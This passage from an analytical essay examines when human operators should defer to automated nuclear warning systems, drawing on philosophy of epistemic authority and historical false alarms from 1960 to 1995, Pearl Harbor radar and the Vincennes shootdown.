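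As with sensors, the four officers' judgements can be added together only if they are independent, which they are not if three of the officers repeat what the senior officer thinks. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an essay on how to rely on other people's judgement, lists "information cascades and correlated failures" among the dangers of deference. If preemption were official policy and every officer adopted the machine's verdict before reporting, the commander would receive five reports of an attack that all rest on one piece of evidence, and she might not know it.

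### Whether a machine can be an authority

The strongest rule of deference to machines is Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, from *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so humanity should defer to it "whenever feasible" (cited in the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*). Like the track-record argument, it justifies deference by the machine's reliability, but that reliability is predicted rather than demonstrated. Bostrom introduces the principle while discussing which goals to give a superintelligence, assuming that people can already make it pursue whatever goals they choose.

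The principle gives the operator a reason to accept the system's reports only if they match what the system has worked out, and a warning centre can't assume that they do. Under the definition of authority that Lange adopts from Jäger, an authority must be able to help someone find the truth, because it is in a much better position to do so, and must also be prepared to help. A system that an enemy has taken over might have better information than anyone in the building and still fail to qualify because it isn't prepared to help.

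Rico Hauswald has argued that some of today's AI systems should count as authorities. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that AI functions as an authority because people relate to it much as they do to human experts: it has knowledge they lack, they can't fully follow how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea that predictive accuracy amounts to genuine expertise or could oblige people to rely on the machine. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI as a source of testimony, questions the habit of revising human concepts until they fit AI.

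Whether a warning system counts as an "expert" matters little to its operator. The track-record argument for deferring to it requires only that it be right more often than she is, and even a thermometer can meet that standard without any expertise. The more important difference is that she can ask a human expert for reasons, which she often can't do with a machine.

### Lange's conditions

Lange rejects preemption for AI and offers a total evidence view in its place. The user should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

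- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Unreliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

An operator who sees no threat, but would probably have missed a real one, meets none of these conditions. But she meets the last one if a diplomat has just told her that the other country is testing a rocket this afternoon, because satellite data could not include that conversation.

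It is hard to say whether a nuclear alarm ever meets the condition that a source be an authority on the question at hand. Engineers can validate a launch detector on ordinary rocket launches, so it may be an authority on whether a rocket has taken off. Nobody has validated any system on whether a launch is the start of a nuclear attack, so on a strict reading of the condition, the operator should never defer to a warning system on that question.

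Lange's rule also doesn't quite match his definition. He defines the machine's output as one reason among others, which gives 89% in the example. But under his rule the user defers unless one of the four conditions holds, which seems closer to preemption with exceptions. The rule is easier to follow under pressure, but the definition is the better guide when the operator has to report how sure she is.

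Lange concedes that few current AI systems would qualify for deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice that one of the conditions applies. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, because doctors use them for a narrow task after rigorous clinical validation and can question odd results.

### If the machine may be broken

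The 95% describes a machine in working order. Suppose there is a probability f that it has broken down and its output is no better than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy is then:

0.95 × (1 − f) + 0.5 × f = 0.95 − 0.45f

The machine's overall accuracy falls below the person's 70% only when the chance of a fault is above about 56%. If that chance is 30%, the machine is still 65% likely to be correct when the two disagree. A vague suspicion of a fault is therefore a poor reason to override it.

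That 56% is the chance of a fault before she counts the disagreement itself as evidence. A working machine would disagree with her in 32% of cases and a broken one in 50%, so a disagreement raises a 10% chance of a fault to 15%, and a 56% chance to 66%.

Other faults are more dangerous than a coin toss. The table assumes that the machine reports an attack and the person sees none.

| What the machine does when it is faulty | Prior chance of a fault above which the person's view wins |
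|---|---|
| Gives random output | 56% |
| Reports an attack whatever the facts | 38% |
| Gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, because an enemy controls it | 28% |

These figures show why the disagreement between the two views matters less than it seems to. Under either view, the operator should trust the machine if she knows it is working, unless she has unusually good evidence of her own, and ignore it if she knows it is broken. Most of the practical difficulty is in finding out whether it is working.

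*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on its authority. When a warning system reports an attack but the operator's radar shows nothing, the blank radar is evidence about both the attack and the system. A preemptionist can reply that the system's verdict replaces only the operator's reasons about the attack, and that she may keep any evidence about the system. But then she has to keep checking the radar, and if the radar is good, she will end up doing nearly everything the total evidence view requires.

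### Opacity and hidden failure

The "black box" problem applies especially to neural networks, programs that find patterns in data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that people sometimes can't even reproduce such a network's decision. Lange gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features counted most, and then stops using her own medical reasoning.

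Opacity doesn't make a machine less accurate. Lange himself cites Durán and Jongsma, who argued in 2021 that trust in AI depends on reliable outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. People likewise trust thermometers because their readings are reliable.

The main problem is that the operator can't tell whether the system has already used her evidence. Suppose her radar shows no attack. If the system included that reading in its calculation and still reported an attack, she should put the probability of an attack at 95%, because adjusting for the radar again would count it twice. If the system had no access to the radar, the probability is only 49%. A list of the data the system used would help her a lot in working out which figure applies, even if she didn't understand the whole calculation.

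Human experts often show when a question is beyond their expertise. Lange points out that machines don't hesitate or express doubt as people do, so users may assume that a machine with a good record is infallible. Generative AI can make this worse. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the Federation of American Scientists warns that such systems can confidently present false content, which would be especially dangerous in early warning or decision support.

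The operator could try to question a system that uses language, as she would a colleague. Alnasser and colleagues tested how 14 models react to being questioned. Simulated users disputed the models' answers on subjects such as health, law and history, in terms ranging from mild doubt to flat contradiction. Another AI model classified the 32,340 replies.

The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, although 85% of replies validated the user, for instance with praise or an apology. Even when a model explicitly apologised, it kept its claim 59% of the time. One small model dropped its claim in 40% of replies, while GPT-5.2 did so in only 0.8%. Alnasser and colleagues describe these reactions without grading them, so their figures don't show how often a model was right to keep its claim. They also cite a 2024 finding that models reversed about 46% of their answers when the user merely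 asked whether they were sure, and became less accurate as a result. An operator who took wavering as a sign of error would often mistake a model's politeness for an error.

People can also be confidently wrong, so the contrast with machines is easy to overstate. Engineers can at least build self-tests and displays of uncertainty into a machine, but it is harder to determine whether these would reveal the faults that matter.

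### Lost skill and untested records

Lange also discusses what he calls expertise atrophy. Experts who always defer to a machine may lose the ability to check it, and will then be of little help when it fails. Anna Gielas makes a similar argument about autonomous warfare in *Survival* (2025), the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. She argues that interfaces must keep people actively engaged so that they are ready to intervene.

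In this example, the machine would quickly become harder to overrule if the person lost skill, even if the machine got no better. If her accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, her view would prevail only when the chance of a random fault was above 78%. At 50% accuracy, it could never prevail.

Lange expects the total evidence view to reduce this danger, because users must stay alert to reasons for withholding deference. That seems optimistic, because if the machine is nearly always right, users who weigh its verdict will nearly always agree with it, and they may get lazy about the weighing. Preemption doesn't forbid practice. An agency could have operators record their own assessment before they see the machine's and still tell them to follow the machine. This would maintain their skill and give the agency independent judgements to check the system against.

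For nuclear attacks, the machine's 95% accuracy can be estimated only from tests, simulations and ordinary launches. Michael Horowitz and others have long worried about misplaced confidence in military technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a life cycle in which a technology's "perceived and actual effectiveness" differ, and warns that overconfidence could increase the risk of nuclear accidents. If a machine that scored 95% in tests were right only 65% of the time in a real crisis, the person, at 70%, would be more accurate.

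The person's 70% also comes from exercises, so the objection lowers the confidence we should have in both the person and the system. It favours the person only if people cope better than machines with situations new to both. That may well be true of rigid software, but it needs evidence for each system, and a good test result is still better evidence than none.

### The argument from responsibility

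These objections all concern whether the machine is right. Many people would keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons even if the machine were always right, because a person must answer for a decision that could kill millions. Lange separates this moral argument, based on accountability and autonomy, from his own argument that human oversight is useful because people can notice errors.

Shanahan (2025), a lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that decisions to launch nuclear weapons "should remain the sole domain of human leaders". In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) cites General Anthony Cotton's testimony that AI would remain subordinate to the "authority and accountability vested in humans". Peters would use AI to help the military understand how a conflict might escalate, but thinks the risks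 of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the debate over autonomous weapons, with its emphasis on accountability, has shaped the debate over AI and nuclear weapons.

The argument from responsibility is a good reason to let a person decide, but it gives that person no reason to disbelieve the machine. A surgeon is responsible for an operation and would be to blame if she ignored a reliable scan. Similarly, a president who dismissed a well-founded warning because it came from a computer would be accountable for the deaths that followed.

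Responsibility also means little if the person has no real chance to judge. NTI (2025), a report based on interviews with 32 experts, raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other technologies can make the information people use to decide less reliable. A president who approves a launch within minutes, based on a verdict nobody can examine, will take the blame for a decision over which they had little control.

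Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, combines the moral and epistemic arguments in "Salvific User Error", an article in IISS's *Survival* (2026). According to a detailed summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he argues that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which depend on people. In his view, human doubt, fear and caution have kept deterrence stable, despite being apparent flaws. He would use AI to analyse data and improve reliability but keep it out of launch decisions.

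Orlando's historical evidence is weaker than it looks. He relies on Cold War false alarms that people rightly disbelieved, but those people never faced a real nuclear attack, so the cases don't show whether they would have recognised one. An operator who dismissed every alarm would have the same perfect record. Petrov, one of his main examples, also did more than hesitate, since he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. Under the total evidence view, people should use this sort of independent evidence.

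Orlando also argues that AI copes badly with new situations, and mentions that GPT-4 could not explain its own thinking. That model dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about later systems. His point about caution is stronger, because it concerns when to act more than what to believe. People who are reluctant to kill millions in effect set a very high threshold for launching, which is sensible. Engineers could give a machine an equally high threshold, but they would have to choose the number in advance, and the machine would apply it without reconsidering.

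He admits that nobody could guarantee compliance with a ban on automated launch decisions, but he finds an odd consolation in this, because even the suspicion that retaliation might be automatic helps to deter an attack. This is compatible with his case for human control, since a state that keeps people in charge can benefit from the suspicion for as long as its enemy can't be certain whether the decision is automated.

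## False alarms in nuclear warning systems, 1960 to 1995

Orlando is one of many who use Cold War false alarms to argue that people should doubt warning systems. Between 1960 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian systems raised at least five serious false alarms, and each time people stopped short of a nuclear response. Their reasons for doubting the system varied widely, and some were much better than others. The evidence is also uneven, because Congress and the Pentagon left detailed records of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, while most of what the public knows about the Soviet alarm of 1983 comes from one man's memory.

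### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland warned NORAD of a massive Soviet missile attack, with a certainty of 99.9%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had detected the rising moon. The system's designers had not allowed for this, according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

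This could happen without any component failing. A radar uses the time an echo takes to return to calculate an object's distance. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, while one from a missile a few thousand kilometres away takes a few hundredths of a second. A radar that sends out pulses in quick succession can therefore register the moon's late echo as a prompt one from something much closer. The 99.9% figure could account only for explanations the designers had considered, so it did not measure the chance that they had missed one.

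Radars of this type gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. In a television re-creation described in Time's *Television Actuals*, more than a hundred objects seemed to be crossing the pole towards the United States, but the computers identified no launch or impact points for them. The NORAD commander decided that it was not an attack. The missing points were a good reason for his decision if the computers would normally have calculated both for a real missile. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made it an odd time for him to attack.

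However, a television programme is weak evidence of what an officer was thinking. The National Security Archive, citing a once-secret 1975 history of American warning systems by the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports only that people quickly understood the warning was false.

### How often the American system raised an alarm

By the late 1970s the United States had warning satellites as well as radars, and false indications of an attack were part of the daily routine. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the best public count. The two senators wrote it for the Senate Armed Services Committee after the alarms of June 1980, and counted the conferences that officers called at each of the three levels.

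| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore had to consider a possible threat to North America about once every four days. Most of these cases began with a sensor detecting something real, because many things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat much as a missile does. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data, perhaps two or three times a year. NORAD could give the senators only this rough figure because it had kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

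Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands in training, and the early path of one suggested that it might hit the United States.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that alarms of this kind could happen again because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. The other two conferences followed failures in NORAD's own equipment, which GAO considered preventable.

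### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard. The alert lasted six minutes, according to Borning.

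The apparent attack was a simulation. GAO found that test data had entered the live warning computers by mistake. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Staff were using simulation software to test a new computer system, and for some reason its output passed into the regular warning display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote to the head of the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

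Simulated data is especially hard to recognise as false because it is designed to look real. A good exercise would include launch points, which the moon's echoes lacked. Officers would struggle to detect such an error from the display alone and would need evidence from outside the computer. They had that evidence, because the sensors themselves were detecting nothing. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

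The false alarm might have been much more frightening for someone further from the sensors. In a memoir that the Archive quotes, Robert Gates, a former White House aide, retells a story he heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A military assistant woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles, then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling the president when the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

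The Archive dates this call to 9 November 1979, and Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes. But *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) connects the "3am phone call" with the alarm of 3 June 1980. The time and the numbers fit June better, since displays that night showed 200 missiles shortly before 2:30 a.m. and 2,020 a few minutes later. The story is second-hand either way. If it is roughly true, Brzezinski heard the number of missiles well before he heard the main reason to doubt it.

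NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but could not get the money. After the incident, it built a separate test centre for $16 million.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him. Officers who dismiss false alarms every week get better at recognising them, but they may also become complacent and dismiss a real one.

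### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the machine that assembled the messages failed and began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending, and according to Borning the messages carried none of the standard checks for errors.

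The fault first appeared on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at a reserve command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted longer. Podvig has pieced together this sequence from declassified documents that do not always agree.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
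| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC apparently tells the crews to shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
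| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the Secretary of State that each of the June alarms had lasted about three minutes. That fits the time between the first display and NORAD's first all-clear, but the alert continued for another half hour.

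Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The best of these reasons came from the sensors. Satellites and the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could therefore check NORAD's summary against data that a fault in NORAD's messages could not affect. This only partly provided the independent channel required by the earlier arithmetic, because SAC had no direct link to the radars that track land-based missiles.

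The other two reasons were also good, but the officers were lucky to have them. A single real attack would not appear as 2,020 missiles at one headquarters and none at another. At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 missiles that had already landed, which anyone in the building could see was false. A fault that sent the same plausible number to every command post would have been much harder to spot.

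On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the error by running the system as it had been on 3 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines. By then the command posts had a special telephone line for warning each other of false displays, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated on 5 June. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June, but this appears to be a mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, states that the alarm stayed below that level.

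It is not entirely certain that a faulty chip was the cause. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. Podvig points out that a chip that inserts 2s doesn't quite explain a display of 9,000 missiles, or the 6 that the Pentagon saw on 6 June.

Congress's two reports differed on the danger. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war and argued that the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the machine. Both could be right, because a state can alarm its enemy without coming close to launching weapons. About 100 bomber crews started their engines on 3 June, and Borning thinks Soviet observers may well have noticed some of the preparations.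 If the Soviet Union had raised its own alert in response, the Americans would have had a real sign of danger as well as the false one. Pentagon officials detected no such rise but would not rule out that a future false alarm could start a chain reaction.

NORAD changed the format of the test messages, added checks on outgoing messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC changed the rules for its duty officer. Until June 1980, he had to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack and was not required to judge whether NORAD's message was true. Under the new rules, he had to compare the message with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

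### What June 1980 implies for AI

Podvig argues from these alarms that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people have checklists and tend to follow them. On 3 June officers had direct sensor data and NORAD's word that nothing was happening, and they still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig sees no good reason for either conference that day. He finds it even harder to explain why SAC sounded the alarm on 6 June, when everybody knew the system was producing errors, and then took 13 minutes to stand down after the conference had ended.

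He then asks the reader to imagine that the display had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment. A call to NORAD might not have settled anything, because the people there might not have known how the system reached it.

Podvig's comparison can be extended. An AI system that combined all the data would probably give every command post the same coherent picture, which would remove two of the three reasons for disbelief in 1980. That would leave officers with the direct sensor data, which they could use as a separate check only if they still received it and knew whether the AI system had already taken it into account.

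Podvig also thinks that "sound judgement" depends more on procedure than it seems to. If planners assume that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, that assumption shapes the checklists and the people who use them. His example is the "air of confusion" that Hart and Goldwater noticed after officers had recognised the data as false. The senators worried that an enemy could create such confusion on purpose by feeding in stray data before a real attack. An officer trained to expect this trick would have reason to keep worrying even about obviously wrong data.

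Podvig may be too hard on the officers. He knows that no attack was coming, but SAC's duty officer had only minutes to decide whether to take a reversible precaution. Sending crews to their aircraft requires little evidence, because it does little harm if the alarm is false and could save the bombers if it is real.

The officers also seem to have disbelieved the alarm quite early. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous". But if it is even partly true, the trouble on 3 June came less from trust in the machine than from the lack of a quick way to act on distrust. Podvig suggests it might have helped if the checklist had included an option for an officer who does not trust the system and cannot explain its behaviour. Such an option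 would be an easy improvement to any warning system, with or without AI.

He tentatively concludes that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it may matter more than whether the technology is old-fashioned or AI. The June 1980 false alarm partly supports this, because the fault caused an alarm only because the system was designed to test its lines with messages that looked like attack warnings. But engineers could trace that fault by following a message from one machine to the next, and tracing an error through a neural network would be much harder.

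### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's launch-detection satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the alarm at its highest level of reliability. Petrov told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm, according to Imbrie and Buchanan's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*.

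Accounts broadly agree on these events, but much less on why Petrov disbelieved the alarm and what would have happened if he had believed it. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with him, opens by saying he decided not to report the alarm to his superiors, but later says he called headquarters to report a malfunction. So he did report the alarm, but he gave his superiors his own conclusion instead of the computer's.

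Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. This argument has merit and doesn't depend on any sensor. Suppose that one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number would then be ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. But the one in 20 is an assumption about American plans, which Petrov could not check. The United States might have fired a few missiles at the Soviet leaders before launching the rest.

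The fact that ground radar detected nothing is weaker evidence than it appears. Physics Today lists it among Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false, but adds that the radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. At first it would have shown nothing even in a real attack, and he may already have decided by the time the lack of a detection was informative. The BBC describes another source, a group of "satellite radar operators" who told him they had registered no missiles. The rules treated them as a support service and required him to base his decision on the computer. Nobody can judge how strong their report was as evidence without knowing what they could see and how soon.

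Petrov also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. The strength and clarity of the alarm made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that any target could pass them all under the circumstances. Treating a strong alarm as a sign of error makes sense if real launches usually give messier data than faults do. An experienced officer might know this about a particular machine, but it would be dangerous as a general rule because it would lead people to doubt the best evidence of a real attack.

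The BBC reports that Petrov, thirty years later, thought the odds had been 50-50, and that he was never sure the alarm was false. Imbrie and Buchanan describe the 50% as an estimate he reached in the bunker before he called headquarters. The difference matters because, if he thought at the time that an attack was as likely as not, he told his superiors something much more definite than he believed. On the usual view of a duty officer's job, he should have passed on the alarm together with his doubts.

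The best defence of Petrov's actions is that he could not trust his superiors to handle an uncertain report. The BBC describes retaliation as "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983, and Physics Today and Imbrie and Buchanan agree. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. If a report of an attack would have led straight to a launch, Petrov was in effect deciding whether to launch, and a 50% chance that the attack was real was far too low to justify that.

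However, none of these three accounts includes evidence from the people who would have made the decision. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that went no further, one level below the point at which leaders decide whether to launch. Petrov's superiors could also have waited for the ground radar, since by his own account he knew after 23 minutes that nothing had happened. But Soviet procedures gave satellite confirmation less weight in a crisis than in calm times, so his superiors might have required less evidence than usual. A report of an attack would have increased the danger, but the claim that it would have started a war remains unproven.

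Petrov believed that his colleagues would have raised the alarm if they had been on duty. He was the only officer on the team with a civilian education, and he told the BBC that the others "were taught to give and obey orders". His claim is plausible but cannot be tested. If he was right, the safety of the Soviet system that night depended on which officer was on duty.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

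On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the direction of the Norwegian coast. At first it looked as though it might be a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, but scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

The radar correctly detected a large rocket in flight; the mistake was about the rocket's purpose. Better radar could not have completely removed that mistake, because the most useful evidence was a letter in a government office. The operators lacked the kind of outside information that would have justified overriding the system under Lange's conditions.

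The 1995 rocket alarm got further than any of the others. Barrett and colleagues rate it as roughly equal to a missile attack conference, at which leaders had to decide whether to retaliate and chose not to. In their model, Russian leaders have almost no time to decide in such a case, but in 1995 they evidently waited long enough to see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Either they had more time than the model assumes, or they accepted the risk of waiting.

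Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve many missiles is only as reliable as one's knowledge of how the enemy intends to fight. It would have applied even more strongly to a single rocket, but planners had long feared that an enemy might begin by exploding one warhead high above a country to disable its radars and communications. To an officer with that plan in mind, one missile would look like the start of an attack.

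### A record without a real attack

There was no real attack in any of the five cases, which is also the weakness of Orlando's evidence. They therefore can't show how often operators would dismiss a warning of a real attack.

Over 18 months, American officers considered 147 possible threats, none of which led to a missile attack conference. If all such cases were alike, this would put the chance of a false alarm leading to one below about 2%, with 95% confidence. But there were no real attacks in the record, so it is compatible with any chance from 0% to 100% that the same officers would dismiss a real one.

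Hart and Goldwater praised the officers for recognising the false data, then asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. They did not answer the question, and could not have done so from the events they were investigating.

The list of incidents is also incomplete, probably in a way that favours human judgement. States keep their failures secret. In 1987, Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed, although Petrov's alarm had happened four years earlier. Petrov kept silent for ten years. And if somebody had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it, so the perfect record is weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems.

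Most of the well-documented alarms also happened in fairly calm times. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in work summarised by the National Security Archive, that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Officers would then have been less ready to blame the computer, as Borning also expects. They would have been partly right, because a real attack is more likely during a crisis.

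Borning describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when four alarming reports reached American commanders in Europe. The unidentified jets reported over Turkey were swans, the reported 100 Soviet fighters over Syria were an escort for the Syrian president, the British bomber reported shot down had suffered a mechanical failure, and the Russian fleet reported on the move was on a planned exercise. The reports had no common cause, but the crisis made it natural to read them as parts of one attack. Some false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, though few people knew about them for years.

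Everyone who doubted the warnings was right, so their success doesn't show whether they reasoned well or guessed luckily. A better test is whether each reason for doubt would have been absent in a real attack. The silent sensors of June 1980 pass easily, because real missiles would have set them off. Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more missiles passes if he was right about American plans. The lack of confirmation from ground radar fails for the first few minutes, when the radar could not yet have detected real missiles.

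His distrust of the satellites is a different kind of reason. An alarm from an unreliable system is weak evidence of an attack, so it should change the operator's beliefs only a little. That can justify ignoring the alarm, but it is not evidence that no attack is under way. An officer who distrusted a new system just as much during a real attack would have had the same reason to dismiss the warning, and would have been wrong.

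## Accidents in which the machine was right, or was wrongly obeyed

The officers who doubted nuclear alarms never faced a real nuclear attack. Accidents outside nuclear warning show what happens when people dismiss or misread correct data, and when they trust a machine that is wrong.

### Opana Point, 1941

On 7 December 1941, two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar at Opana Point in northern Oahu, Hawaii. Their shift ended at 7 a.m., but the truck taking them to breakfast was late, so they left the set on for practice. At 7:02 they saw an unusually large echo more than 130 miles to the north. It came from the first wave of Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor.

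They called the Army's information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler was on duty. Tyler was a fighter pilot with almost no training for the job, and this was only his second shift. He knew that a group of American B-17 bombers was due from California that morning on a similar course, and he told Lockard not to worry. The attack began about half an hour later.

The radar correctly showed approaching aircraft but could not show whose they were. Tyler had to judge that himself, and his explanation was reasonable given what he knew. A dozen bombers would rarely have produced such a large echo, but by most accounts Lockard never gave him an estimate of the number of aircraft. Tyler did not mention the bombers to Lockard because their flight was secret. No one had told the information centre that an American destroyer had fired on a submarine outside the harbour shortly before 7 a.m.

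The congressional committee that investigated the attack put more of the blame on the Army's commander in Hawaii, who had received warnings that war was close and had not ordered a suitable alert. Tyler thought an attack unlikely largely because of what his superiors had led him to believe. Even so, a few telephone calls would have taken little effort, and he should have made them even if he thought the echo was 95% likely to be friendly.

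### What Aegis recorded aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers, displays and weapons. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The paper uses the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

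The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support this claim. His findings appear with his superiors' comments in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The ship's radar operators could not even tell how big an aircraft was. Aegis recorded measurements, which the crew had to interpret.

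| | What Aegis recorded | What key members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the first missile hit | The aircraft was descending |
| Transponder signal | Only Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots, according to the ship's report afterwards |
| Identity | Only the labels that operators entered: first "unknown, assumed enemy", then "F-14" | An F-14 |

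A transponder is a radio device that answers a query with a code. Airliners use Mode III but not Mode II, while military aircraft can use both, and American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use Mode III and follow airline routes. The Mode III code 6760 was therefore evidence of an airliner, but not proof.

The F-14 report began with a real signal. The crew member responsible for identification queried transponders with a separate device whose range setting did not follow a moving target automatically. He left it on Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off from there. Fogarty concluded that the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The operator attributed the signal to the airliner and announced a possible F-14. Another crew member then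 put that label on the large screens in front of the captain.

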